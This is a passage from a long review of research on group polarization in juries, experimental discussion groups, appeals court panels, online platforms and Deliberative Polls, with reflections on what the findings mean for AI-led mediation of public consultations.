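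The asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised the low ratings too, and they fell. The two scales also differ in how easily jurors can tell that a response is lenient. A rating of 2 out of 8 is plainly lenient, so jurors who choose it know they are being lenient and may look for reasons to be. A figure of $200,000 isn't plainly lenient or severe, because the dollar scale has no midpoint or top. Six people who each favor a modest award already agree that the company should pay something, so they argue about how much. On this reading, the rhetorical advantage can have more effect on the dollar scale.

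The 27 percent figure also excludes juries that awarded nothing, some of which may have moved down to zero during deliberation. The figure would be lower as a share of all juries that considered dollar awards.

Deliberation also made dollar awards less predictable. When a jury gives weight to its most extreme member, its award depends partly on who happens to be on the jury. In the example, if the juror who favored $10 million had instead favored $1 million, the median would still be $400,000, but the mean would fall from about $2 million to about $517,000.

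People deciding on rules for AI may face similar questions, such as how much a company should pay a user whom its chatbot harmed with false medical advice. A mediator that asks a group to agree on a sum risks the same upward shift. It could instead ask for a rating on a scale with described steps, then convert the rating to money by a rule set in advance. It could also show the median of the members' private figures next to any proposed sum, so that everyone can see how far the proposal has moved. The jury experiment supports the first idea more directly because it tested ratings as well as dollars, though the ratings also polarized.

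### Ten groups in Colorado

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people in ten groups. Half were in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and half in Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Members rated their own views before and after the discussion on a ten-point scale, where higher scores were more liberal.

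| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of liberal groups | 8.07 | 8.50 | +.43 |
| Mean of conservative groups | 3.48 | 2.26 | −1.22 |
| Between-group gap | 4.59 | 6.24 | +1.65 |
| Median standard deviation within a group | 1.17 | .69 | −.48 |

Both sides polarized, the gap between them grew by more than a third, and the members of each group came to agree with each other much more closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, P is about .05 for the liberals and .14 for the conservatives. The liberals began closer to the end of the scale, but this does not fully explain why they moved less, because they covered less than a quarter of the distance available, while the conservatives covered almost half.

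Groups moved outward in 26 of the 30 discussions. If the discussions were independent and inward and outward movement were equally likely, 26 or more would move outward about three times in 100,000. That overstates the evidence, because the same ten groups held all 30 discussions. A more cautious test counts the groups that moved outward on most issues. If two groups accounted for all four exceptions, the other eight moved outward on every issue, and a count of eight or more would occur by chance between 5 and 6 percent of the time. If the exceptions came from four different groups, all ten moved outward on most issues, which would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. The result is probably real, but ten groups is a small sample.

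Turner's objection to the de Gaulle experiment also applies here, but it is unlikely to explain the conservatives' shift. When views converge near the end of a scale, the recorded average can move even if the true average does not. Suppose the conservatives' true average was 2.26 all along, and the bottom of the scale at first hid how widely their views were spread. If those views followed a bell curve, the recorded standard deviation before discussion would have had to be about 3, far above the median of 1.17.

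The design of Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie's experiment made polarization likely. They screened people so that each group would be like-minded, told the groups to seek consensus, gave them 15 minutes per issue and provided no briefing. They had no groups that mixed liberals with conservatives, and no control group that answered twice without a discussion. The missing control group is the smaller problem, because earlier experiments had found that answering twice did not shift people's answers. But without mixed groups, the experiment cannot separate the effect of talking to like-minded people from the effect of being told to seek consensus.

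An AI mediator almost by definition repeats the instruction to seek consensus. The discussion will often be short as well, because developers use mediators to consult many people cheaply, and participants will again have no briefing unless someone supplies one. A mediator that works only from what participants write cannot give them facts or arguments that none of them knew.

A mediator serving a random sample of a country's citizens would not be working with a like-minded group, but one consulting a product's most enthusiastic users probably would. So would a platform that sorted people by opinion and then wrote a common statement for each cluster. The platform's developers might see these statements as a fair picture of each side's views, although sorting people this way would recreate the like-minded groups of the Colorado experiment.

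An AI mediator can also keep people's positions private, which would weaken social comparison. Members of the Colorado groups, by contrast, heard each other's positions. The Colorado results are therefore a reason to test AI mediators on like-minded groups, but we cannot estimate from them how large the effect would be.

### Like-minded groups compared with mixed ones

Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, made the comparison that the Colorado experiment lacked. They recruited 724 supporters of the Labour and Conservative parties in England, most of whom joined one of 86 video discussions in the autumn of 2021. The topic was the Conservative government's New Plan for Immigration, which would make it harder for asylum seekers who arrived illegally to stay or claim benefits. Groups of six to eight watched a five-minute video and then talked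 for half an hour.

Some groups contained only Labour or only Conservative supporters, and others had equal numbers of each. The researchers assigned people by the alphabetical order of their first names, which should be unrelated to their politics. They did not tell people how the groups were composed, but most worked it out. In the single-party groups, 94 percent of Labour supporters and 77 percent of Conservatives thought that most of their group voted the same way, compared with about 20 percent in the mixed groups.

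Nobody had to reach consensus. A facilitator asked everyone for a brief opinion at the start and then intervened only to keep the conversation going. Another 66 people watched the video but did not discuss it.

| Support for the plan, 0 to 10 | Conservatives | Labour supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average before discussion | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Change in like-minded groups, relative to mixed groups | +.54 | −.65 |
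| Change without discussion, relative to mixed groups | −.15 | +.24 |
| Change in like-minded groups, relative to no discussion | +.69 | −.89 |

The two parties began 5.6 points apart, and like-minded discussion left them about 1.2 points further apart than mixed discussion did. The last row of the table (the difference between the two rows above it) suggests that this happened because like-minded groups became more extreme. Compared with people who had no discussion, mixed groups did not moderate and if anything became slightly more extreme. But only 20 Conservatives and 46 Labour supporters had no discussion, so these comparisons are imprecise, and neither difference between mixed discussion and no discussion was statistically significant.

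Feelings about the parties changed differently. Hobolt and colleagues asked people to rate each party from 0 to 100 and subtracted the rating of the other party from the rating of their own. This gap grew by about 2 points in like-minded groups and shrank by 3.2 in mixed ones. The total difference between the two kinds of group was about 5 points, a little less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and roughly three-fifths of it came from reduced hostility in the mixed groups. So talking with opponents seems to have improved people's feelings about the other party without bringing their opinions on immigration closer together. A developer who measured only how warmly participants felt about each other after an AI-led discussion could easily mistake warmer feelings for closer opinions.

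The effect on feelings is less certain than the effect on opinions. For Conservatives it was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. When the researchers asked about attachment to one's own party and dislike of the other, they found an effect only among Labour supporters. They suggest that supporters of a party in opposition may have more need to defend their identity, but call this speculation. Their participants were also more educated and more interested in politics than most party supporters, and they discussed only one issue.

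Related experiments only partly agree. According to Hobolt and colleagues, Levendusky and Stecula found in 2021 that Americans became less hostile to the other party after talking in mixed groups. But those groups had also read articles about agreement between the parties, while the like-minded groups had read about division, so either the articles or the mix of people could explain the difference. In 2022 Santoro and Broockman paired people with someone from the other party for a video call. Hostility fell when the pairs described their idea of a perfect day, but not when they discussed what was good about their own party and bad about the other. The English groups became less hostile even though they argued about immigration. They differed from the American pairs in size, country and topic, and any of these might explain the conflicting results.

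The findings on opinions are more consistent, although in some experiments like-minded groups with strong rules for respectful and balanced discussion became more moderate in their views. The English facilitators enforced no such rules, and polarization occurred in the groups they led. An AI facilitator that only invites people to speak and asks follow-up questions would do much the same job, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent polarization in a like-minded group.

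The English experiment also shows that groups can polarize without being told to agree. Removing the consensus instruction from an AI mediator might reduce the pressure on dissenters, but participants would still hear mostly one side. Changing who takes part, or adding arguments the group lacks, addresses this more directly.

Participants are unlikely to notice the shift. Jessica Keating and colleagues had small like-minded groups discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. People underestimated how much the discussion had polarized them because they misremembered their earlier views. Asking users after an AI-led discussion whether it changed their minds is therefore a poor substitute for recording their views beforehand.

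## Records of judges' panels and online communities

In most experiments, strangers talk for less than an hour and nothing depends on what they decide. Judges and members of online forums deal with the same people for years, and a judge's vote can determine whether someone stays in prison. Researchers can therefore use their records to see whether groups behave the same way when the stakes are real and the contact is repeated. But people usually choose their groups, so the members of an extreme group may have been extreme before they joined. Researchers also rarely know what anyone privately thought before the discussion, which they need to know to calculate P.

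### Three judges assigned almost at random

In the US federal courts of appeals, panels of three judges decide most cases by majority vote. Presidents appoint these judges for life, so researchers use the appointing president's party as a rough measure of a judge's leanings. The courts assign judges and cases to panels more or less at random. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) lists the main departures from randomness, such as vacations, conflicts of interest and the schedules of semi-retired judges, none of which should depend on how strong a case is. Over many cases, panels of three Republican appointees and panels of three Democratic appointees therefore hear equally strong cases, so a consistent difference in their rulings must come from the judges.

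Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, used this to study 14,874 votes in 4,958 published decisions in politically contested areas of law. They counted a vote as liberal if it fit the stereotype of a liberal vote, such as one for a worker who alleged sex discrimination. The table covers the areas in which Republican and Democratic appointees voted differently.

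| The judge's two colleagues | Liberal votes by Republican appointees | Liberal votes by Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Two Republican appointees | 30% | 45% |
| One of each | 35% | 51% |
| Two Democratic appointees | 44% | 63% |

The party of a judge's colleagues mattered about as much as the judge's own. A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted much like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones. In affirmative action cases, lone Republican appointees supported the program 65 percent of the time and lone Democratic appointees 61 percent. On one-party panels, the rates were 37 percent for Republican appointees and 82 percent for Democratic ones. *Going to Extremes* (Sunstein, 2009) reports a similar pattern in a larger collection of votes, in which the parties' appointees differed by 15 percentage points overall and by 34 points on one-party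 panels.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the wide gap between one-party panels largely to group polarization. But nobody recorded what the judges thought before they conferred. If judges on one-party panels voted exactly as they would alone, and judges on mixed panels gave way to each other, the table would look the same, although no one had become more extreme. The votes are good evidence that judges influence each other, but they cannot show how much of the gap comes from like-minded panels polarizing and how much from mixed panels moderating.

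### Areas where no effect appeared

Sunstein and colleagues found no meaningful effect of either a judge's own party or the party of the other judges on the panel in three areas: criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken private property without compensation, and challenges to Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. The commerce cases left little room for an effect because judges of both parties voted to uphold the law at least 95 percent of the time.

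In abortion and capital punishment cases, by contrast, a judge's own party mattered but the colleagues' party did not. Republican appointees cast pro-choice votes 50 percent of the time on all-Republican panels and 53 percent of the time with two Democratic colleagues. Democratic appointees did so 68 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the panel. Sunstein later added national security to these two areas, and suggests that judges' convictions on such subjects are too strong for colleagues to change. If so, people discussing how a chatbot should talk about abortion may change their views less than people discussing a question they have hardly considered.

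Some of these null results may only reflect small samples. The 2004 study had 101 abortion cases, or about 50 votes for each combination of a judge's party and colleagues, so chance could easily hide a difference of 10 points. The finding on criminal appeals came from 1,176 cases in three courts. Cohen examined about 650,000 decisions of all kinds from 1985 to 2020 and found that judges' parties did affect criminal appeals.

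### What one dissenting judge changes

Results differ between one-party panels and panels with one judge from the other party, even though the other two judges can outvote that judge. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a lone Democratic appointee decides the case if the two Republican appointees disagree. In the areas where the panel's makeup affected the result, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 50 percent. The table compares the actual panel decisions with those that independent votes at these rates would produce.

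| Panel | Liberal decisions if judges voted independently | Actual liberal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 27% | 29% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 34% | 36% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 42% | 49% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 50% | 64% |

The liberal rate differs by 35 points between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels, compared with the 23 points predicted if judges voted independently, so adding up independent votes cannot explain the whole gap. Adding one Democratic appointee to an otherwise Republican panel raises the liberal rate by 7 points, as predicted. Adding one Republican appointee to an otherwise Democratic panel lowers it by 15 points, almost twice the predicted 8. The comparison is rough because the individual voting rates behind the predictions already include the influence of colleagues.

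Cohen found a smaller version of the same asymmetry in about half a million cases where one side looked weaker, such as a prisoner or an immigrant facing the government. The weaker side won 15 percent of the time before three Republican appointees, 16 percent with one Democratic appointee on the panel, 17 percent with two and 20 percent with three. A lone Republican appointee thus lowered the success rate by 3 points, while a lone Democratic appointee raised it by 1. Cohen leaves open why the effects differ. The rates span only 5 points, probably because this collection includes the many routine appeals that the earlier study left out.

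This influence is rarely visible in a single decision, because 97 percent of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous. Cohen found that results varied with the judges' political parties even among unanimous decisions, although two former chief judges had argued that so much agreement shows that law, not politics, decides most cases. Three judges may all sign a ruling that three others would have unanimously rejected. Similarly, when every member of a group accepts a statement drafted by an AI mediator, a different group might have accepted a different one.

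### Deference, persuasion and the threat of exposure

A judge who disagrees with the other two on a panel has good reasons to go along with them. A dissent takes time to write, seldom changes the outcome, and can annoy colleagues the judge will work with for years. Sunstein and colleagues describe an informal bargain in many courts, in which judges agree not to dissent from each other's opinions unless they disagree very strongly. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013) also reports a significant tendency for judges in the minority to conform. Repeated contact may therefore strengthen conformity without changing anyone's mind, whereas strangers in an experiment have no working relationship to protect.

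Deference explains why lone judges vote with the majority, but not why majorities moderate. Majorities may moderate because the lone judge persuades them, because they want a third signature and would rather not answer a dissent, or because a dissent could expose an error. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller tested the last explanation, known as the whistleblower effect, using cases in which the law then required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. When the majority could be expected to dislike the agency's decision, one-party panels accepted it in 7 of 21 cases and mixed panels in 47 of 76. When the majority could be expected to like the decision, having a judge from the other party made no significant difference. These results fit the whistleblower theory, but 21 cases are few, and a majority that simply wanted to accommodate a colleague might behave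 similarly.

Later studies don't settle on one mechanism. Kim (2009), in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, found no evidence in sex discrimination cases that panel effects depended on the Supreme Court's leanings, as they should if judges feared that a dissent would attract that court's attention. The effects depended instead on the leanings of the whole regional court, whose judges can rehear a panel's case together. *Deferring, Deliberating, or Dodging Review* (2022) examined search-and-seizure cases from 1953 to 2010 and found some evidence for deference, persuasion and strategy, with strategy appearing to matter most.

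*Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns* (Fischman, 2015) offers a simpler explanation of the voting patterns. It reanalyzes eleven earlier studies, along with three new sets of cases, and argues that judges respond to their colleagues' votes and not to their colleagues' party or other characteristics. Measured this way, colleagues' influence was very similar across almost every type of case. Colleagues' party would then matter only where judges from different parties vote differently, which could explain the weak effects in criminal appeals without assuming that judges think more independently there. This explanation also weakens the case for group polarization, because a general pull toward agreement would produce much of the pattern on its own.

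### Change over decades

People who meet repeatedly might polarize a little each time. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, calls such meetings "iterated polarization games" and predicts that like-minded people who meet regularly, without sustained exposure to other views, will move especially far. Courts are a poor test of this prediction because judges keep changing panels and often sit with appointees of the other party.

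Appeals judges became more partisan in one respect. Cohen and Dehejia (2024), in *Judges Judging Judges*, studied more than 400,000 appeals to see whether panels favored trial judges from their own party. They found clear signs of this only after 2000. In published cases from that period, panels of three Democratic appointees reversed Republican trial judges about 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic ones, and panels of three Republican appointees reversed Democratic trial judges about 1.3 points more often than Republican ones. The pattern held among appeals judges appointed before 2000, so new appointments cannot be the whole explanation. But American politics outside the courts was also changing, and the records can't be used to separate its influence from that of the judges' discussions.

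### Online communities and the people who leave them

Online forums keep records of the same users for years, but their members choose where to talk and can leave at any time. Suppose a forum has five members with views of .45, .70, .75, .80 and .80 on a question about AI, for a mean of .70. If the first member tires of being outnumbered and leaves, the mean rises to .76. P is .06 and H is .09, so the forum appears to have both polarized and homogenized, although nobody has changed their mind. New members with strong views can shift the average in the same way.

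In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2021) analyzed 5.1 billion comments posted over fourteen years in 10,000 of Reddit's user-run forums. They placed each forum on a left-right scale based on which users it shared with other forums, then followed where individual users commented over time. Political activity became much more polarized around the 2016 US presidential election, entirely because of changes on the right. But few individual users had moved toward the extremes. New users contributed disproportionately to the shift, and how active people had previously been on the site was unrelated to polarization.

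This is strong evidence against the idea that years of discussion on Reddit steadily pushed its users toward the extremes. But the scale measures where people comment, not what they believe. Someone who stayed in one conservative forum and became far more conservative would keep roughly the same score. The study shows that new users can polarize a platform while most users' scores stay about the same, but it cannot rule out that opinions shifted within a forum.

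Ranking algorithms are a further complication because they determine which posts people see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 American users around the 2020 election. For three months, Facebook showed some of them about a third less content from like-minded sources. Compared with users whose feeds stayed the same, this group showed no measurable change on eight attitude measures chosen in advance, including how extreme their political views were and how they felt about the other party.

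The random assignment and large sample make this good evidence that a moderate change in exposure has little effect within three months. It is weaker evidence about how people's views formed, because most users had probably spent years on Facebook already, and removing a cause doesn't always undo its effect. They were also mainly reading posts, whereas the English party supporters who polarized had talked on video.

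A feed's content may matter more than whether its sources are like-minded. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) followed 1,256 volunteers on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then showed people more or fewer of them. Seeing fewer made people's feelings toward the other party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. So an algorithm can change partisan hostility without moving anyone into a new group. However, the study measured feelings, not policy opinions.

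None of these three studies isolates the effect of discussion on members' opinions. A study that did would ask people for their private views when they joined a forum and again later, even if they had left, and would keep the ranking of posts constant. Comparing only the members who stay keeps departures from changing the average, but discussion may move those members more than the ones who leave.

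### Repeated AI-led discussions

A platform that consults the same people every month about an AI system's behavior would face these problems too. If its AI mediator keeps writing statements that suit the majority, people in the minority may leave, and each new statement will be easier to agree on than the last. Developers could mistake this for growing consensus. They can check by asking the people who left what they think, and by reporting changes among continuing members separately from changes in the average. They could also regroup participants for each question, as the courts do with judges, so that nobody always talks with the same like-minded people.

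The appeals court records do not establish that adding one AI dissenter to a group will moderate it. A lone judge has a vote, can publish a dissent that other judges may act on, and will sit with the same colleagues again. An AI facilitator that posts a counterargument usually has none of these advantages, so the group can ignore it without consequence. Human participants in the minority would be in a position closer to a judge's if they could publish their own statement next to the mediator's, especially if someone with the power to change the decision had to read both.

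## Citizen deliberations organized with rules, mixed groups and balanced information

The Colorado groups contained only like-minded people, who received no briefing and were told to seek consensus. Some political scientists organize citizen discussions in nearly the opposite way, and their groups polarize much less. But the two kinds of discussion differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences matter.

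The format with the most evidence is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. Its purpose is to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it works:

1. The organizers draw a random sample of the public and ask for each person's opinions in a private questionnaire, before anyone has seen any material.
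2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views have checked it for accuracy and balance.
3. The organizers assign participants at random to small groups. A trained moderator tries to cover the arguments on both sides without revealing a view.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other, and all the groups meet to hear the answers.
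5. At the end, usually after a long weekend, everyone privately answers the same questionnaire again. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part.

The groups agree on questions for the experts but never on a policy, and they take no votes or shows of hands. Fishkin and colleagues expect this design to weaken both main causes of group polarization. The briefing and the experts supply arguments that a group lacks, and because people give their opinions in private questionnaires, they see fewer of the others' opinions to compare with their own.

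*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarizes guidelines that give moderators a limited role, in which they add no outside information and do not correct false statements. Stanford's online platform, which has had more than 30,000 participants, uses software to moderate. The software limits speaking time, runs a queue and prompts people to discuss arguments from the agenda that the group has neglected. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video, or to use this platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups, so a good agenda and a few automatic prompts may replace much of what a moderator does. The trial did not test whether the platform prevents polarization, because it compared only different versions of an organized deliberation.

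### Twenty-one polls

Luskin and colleagues pooled twenty-one Deliberative Polls, most of them from Britain and the United States. They treated each group's discussion of each issue as one case, for a total of 2,601, and calculated P (movement toward the nearer end of a 0-to-1 scale) and H (the fall in the standard deviation) for each. Only 45.4 percent of cases polarized, and the mean P was −.022, a slight moderation. Views drew together in 59.5 percent of cases, but the mean H was only .013. These movements are small; P would be −.025 if five people in a group of twenty each moved a tenth of the scale toward the middle.

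The article's text gives 372 groups and 5,736 participants, but the polls it lists add up to 397 groups and 6,084 participants. Multiplying groups by issues for each listed poll gives a total of exactly 2,601, so 397 is probably the correct number of groups.

Luskin and colleagues distinguish two ways discussion can change opinions. People may seek approval and avoid disagreement, which should make groups polarize, homogenize and move toward the views of their more socially advantaged members. Or people may weigh the arguments, which should produce none of these effects regularly. The average participant moved by .203, about a fifth of the scale, so the near-zero averages do not mean that everyone kept their opinions. Groups moved toward the initial views of their male, better-educated or wealthier members in slightly less than half of cases. Luskin and colleagues conclude that people were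 mostly weighing the merits, not yielding to social pressure.

But an average near zero can result from large movements in opposite directions. The average group moved by .092 on an issue, regardless of direction. Together with the mean P, this implies that outward movement averaged about .035 across all cases and inward movement about .057. Dividing each figure by the share of cases that moved that way gives about .08 for groups that polarized and .10 for groups that moderated. That is as far as many groups moved in the early experiments on attitudes, though the early groups mostly moved outward.

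Some of this movement is probably noise. If fifteen people each changed their answers by about a fifth of the scale, in random directions, their average would still move by about .05. Even so, anyone who relies on a single group's verdict has a nearly even chance of relying on a group that polarized.

The slight moderation is also doubtful. A group may score just above the midpoint at first partly by luck and fall back later, which shows up in P as moderation. Luskin and colleagues infer from the pattern of results that people weighed the merits. They expect careful thought to make groups more extreme about as often as more moderate, because they assume outside influences distort opinions about equally in both directions. If that assumption is wrong, social pressure in some groups and careful thought in others could produce the same averages.

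### America in One Room

P is a poor measure of the gap between two parties in a mixed group, because the parties' views may cancel out in the average. Fishkin and colleagues measured the gap directly in a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaires at home.

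At the start, 26 of the 47 proposals sharply divided the parties, meaning that most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion were on opposite sides and at least 15 percent of each party had chosen the most extreme answer. The parties moved closer on 22 of these, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the changes as significant. The control group hardly changed. The table gives average support for four of the proposals with the largest shifts.

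| Proposal, from 0 (oppose) to 10 (favor) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 to 2.44 | 7.9 to 5.32 | 4.67 to 2.88 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 to 8.56 | 4.24 to 6.15 | 2.92 to 2.41 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 |

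Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Democratic support for the savings bonds fell from 62 to 21 percent. On all four of these proposals, both parties moved in the same direction rather than toward each other, and the party that started further from that side moved more. The gap shrank even as Democrats polarized on refugees (P = .09) and Republicans polarized on savings bonds (P = .13). On at least eight of the 26 proposals, one party's average moved significantly further from the midpoint. A smaller gap between groups therefore doesn't mean that both became more moderate.

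In both parties, participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved inward on average on all 26 proposals. This alone proves little, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inward. But the most extreme members of the control group had the same room to move, and on every proposal the most extreme participants drew significantly closer together than they did.

Democrats' feelings toward the Republican Party also warmed by 13 points out of 100, and Republicans' feelings toward the Democratic Party by 14. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one fell by 11 points for Democrats and 16 for Republicans, compared with about 3 points in the mixed English groups. The Americans spent a weekend together, with briefings and experts, while the English groups talked for half an hour on video, and any of these differences might explain the larger effect.

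The results may not extend to every kind of disagreement. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that did not sharply divide them. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses Deliberative Polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence opinions, describes the depolarizing effect as limited to complex policy questions, not symbolic ones tied to people's identities. Whether a chatbot should joke about religion may be closer to a symbolic question. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects faded, although participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's more than a year later.

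### What the rest of the table contributes

All the participants in Dallas had the same briefing and heard the same experts, so the overall shifts do not show how much people influenced each other within their small groups. Random assignment to groups can help, because some groups will lean left or right by chance. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) used this variation in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* to study meetings about the US budget deficit held in nineteen cities on one day in June 2010. The 2,793 participants sat at 339 tables of about ten, each with balanced reading material, rules for discussion and a moderator.

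People moved toward the side that the others at their table favored. Esterling and colleagues found that this pull did not grow stronger for conservatives as their table became more conservative, or for liberals as theirs became more liberal. It should have done so if like-minded company makes people extreme. They therefore call the effect persuasion rather than polarization, and they found the same pattern in a 2007 event about health care in California. Participants answered the final questionnaire privately, so they had little reason to pretend to agree.

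This test is narrower than a test of whether P is above zero. If people only move partway toward the average of the others, the pull is steady and their table's average stays the same, but a table could also drift outward under a steady pull. The study is therefore good evidence against polarization that speeds up among like-minded people, but weaker evidence that no table polarized.

Esterling and colleagues found other evidence that people responded to arguments. Among participants who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to move toward cutting programs and conservatives toward taxing the rich. More diverse tables may have made liberals more liberal, but the estimate is too uncertain to count as a finding. The organizers recruited people through local groups instead of drawing a random sample, so the results may apply mainly to people who like attending such meetings.

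*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts to study what people respond to. Language models rated 6,232 statements from a 2021 online poll with 617 participants from 38 American colleges. They rated how far each statement supported the proposal, how well examples or anecdotes backed it up, and how new its ideas were. Goyal and colleagues then compared the average ratings with the change in the group's opinion across 460 combinations of group and topic.

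Groups whose statements all supported a proposal moved 1.60 points further toward it, on a scale from 0 to 10, than groups whose statements were neutral on average. Among people who had not spoken on the topic, the difference was 1.19 points. The 1.60-point difference grew by 0.47 points for each extra point the statements scored on a five-point justification scale. The novelty of the statements had no detectable effect on it.

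This seems to contradict persuasive arguments theory, which holds that an argument must be new to listeners to change their minds. But the models rated whether a statement introduced new ideas without information about which arguments each listener had already heard or read in the briefing. The estimate for novelty is also so imprecise that the true effect could be nearly as large as that of justification.

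The direction of causation is also uncertain. If the briefing had already persuaded most of a group, its members would speak in favor of the proposal and also record a shift toward it. The result for silent participants makes this explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule it out, since they had received the same briefing. The ratings of support are probably good enough for averages. In a check on 40 statements, the language model was usually at least as close to the consensus of three human raters as a fourth human was, though all four humans agreed on only 15 of the statements.

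Goyal and colleagues also examined whether average changes in opinion hide people moving in opposite directions. They used two international online polls run with Meta, one in 2022 about bullying in virtual spaces and one in 2023 about generative AI, both with control groups. For every pair of people, they checked whether the one who initially supported a policy more still did so afterward. Their rank correlations imply that on a typical question in 2022, about 38 percent of pairs swapped places among those who deliberated and 35 percent in the control group. In 2023 the figures were 34 and 31 percent. Deliberation did make people change their views relative to each other, but most of the reshuffling also happens when people just answer the same question twice.

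The control groups' views also drew together without any discussion. On the median question in 2022, their variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 6.8 percent, compared with 4.0 percent among people who deliberated. Deliberation increased disagreement on 39 percent of questions in 2022 and 9 percent in 2023. For a group with a standard deviation of .25, a 6.8 percent fall in variance is an H of about .009. That is most of the .013 in the twenty-one polls, so discussion may have caused little of the slight homogenization there.

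### Separating rules from mixing

Deliberative Polls combine mixed groups with rules, briefings and moderators, so their results cannot show which of these prevents polarization. Experiments in Finland come closer to separating their effects.

In 2012 researchers in the Turku region ran an experiment on immigration in which all groups had the same rules but differed in their mix of opinions. They surveyed a random sample of adults, left out those with moderate views, and randomly assigned volunteers to like-minded or mixed groups. The 207 people who came formed ten groups in favor of immigration, five against it, and eleven mixed groups with four people from each side. Everyone received a briefing on basic facts. A moderator read out the rules, which were to respect other opinions, justify one's own and stay open to different points of view.

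Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with each other. The briefing left out contested subjects such as crime and unemployment, so participants had to raise any arguments about these themselves. But only five groups consisted entirely of opponents. The opponents who came also held milder views than those who stayed away, so the result might differ for people with stronger convictions.

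In a Finnish experiment on immigration, some participants became more extreme and others more moderate. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* that these two sets of participants did not differ in their socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profiles. If this holds more widely, listing such traits in a persona would not help a language model predict which way a person's opinion will move.

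Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, reversed the design of the Turku experiment by keeping every group like-minded and varying the rules. They sorted people by their attitude toward a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned them to discuss with or without deliberative norms, some in person and some online. Only the groups without norms polarized. This is the most direct evidence that organizers can prevent polarization without including people from the opposing side in each group.

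However, the rules may not have worked alone. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of like-minded groups discussing the Swedish language, examines discussion rules together with moderation. A developer who only displayed a list of rules at the start of a chat could not count on the same effect.

The English experiment on immigration, which compared like-minded and mixed groups without strict rules, helps to complete the picture.

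| | Free or lightly led discussion | Discussion with rules and a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | Polarized in England and in the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues | Did not polarize in the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues; opponents of immigration moderated in Turku |
| Mixed groups | No clear change in England | No polarization on average in the twenty-one polls |

Only like-minded groups without rules clearly polarized, which suggests that either mixing people with different views or enforcing rules well may be enough to prevent polarization. But the experiments in the table differ in country, topic and length. A single experiment with all four kinds of group would provide much stronger evidence.

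### Features still bundled together

Deliberative Polls also differ in other ways from the experiments in which groups polarized.

| Feature | Where groups polarized | Deliberative Polls | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Like-minded | Random mix | England, without strict rules; Turku, with them |
| Rules and moderation | None, or light | Both | Strandberg and colleagues, probably as a package |
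| Information | None in Colorado, a short video in England | Balanced briefing and experts | Only information without discussion |
| Task | Consensus in Colorado, none in England | Private judgment | None in these studies |
| Members' positions | Open | Moderators discourage announcing them | None in these studies |
| Time per issue | 15 to 30 minutes | Often 90 minutes, plus a session with experts | None in these studies |

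Fishkin and colleagues report that people who received information without discussing it changed their opinions little or not at all, so the briefing alone cannot explain the shifts. But groups that discuss an issue without a briefing might still polarize, even with good rules. Testing this would require comparing groups with and without a briefing, while keeping the moderators, rules and mix of people the same.

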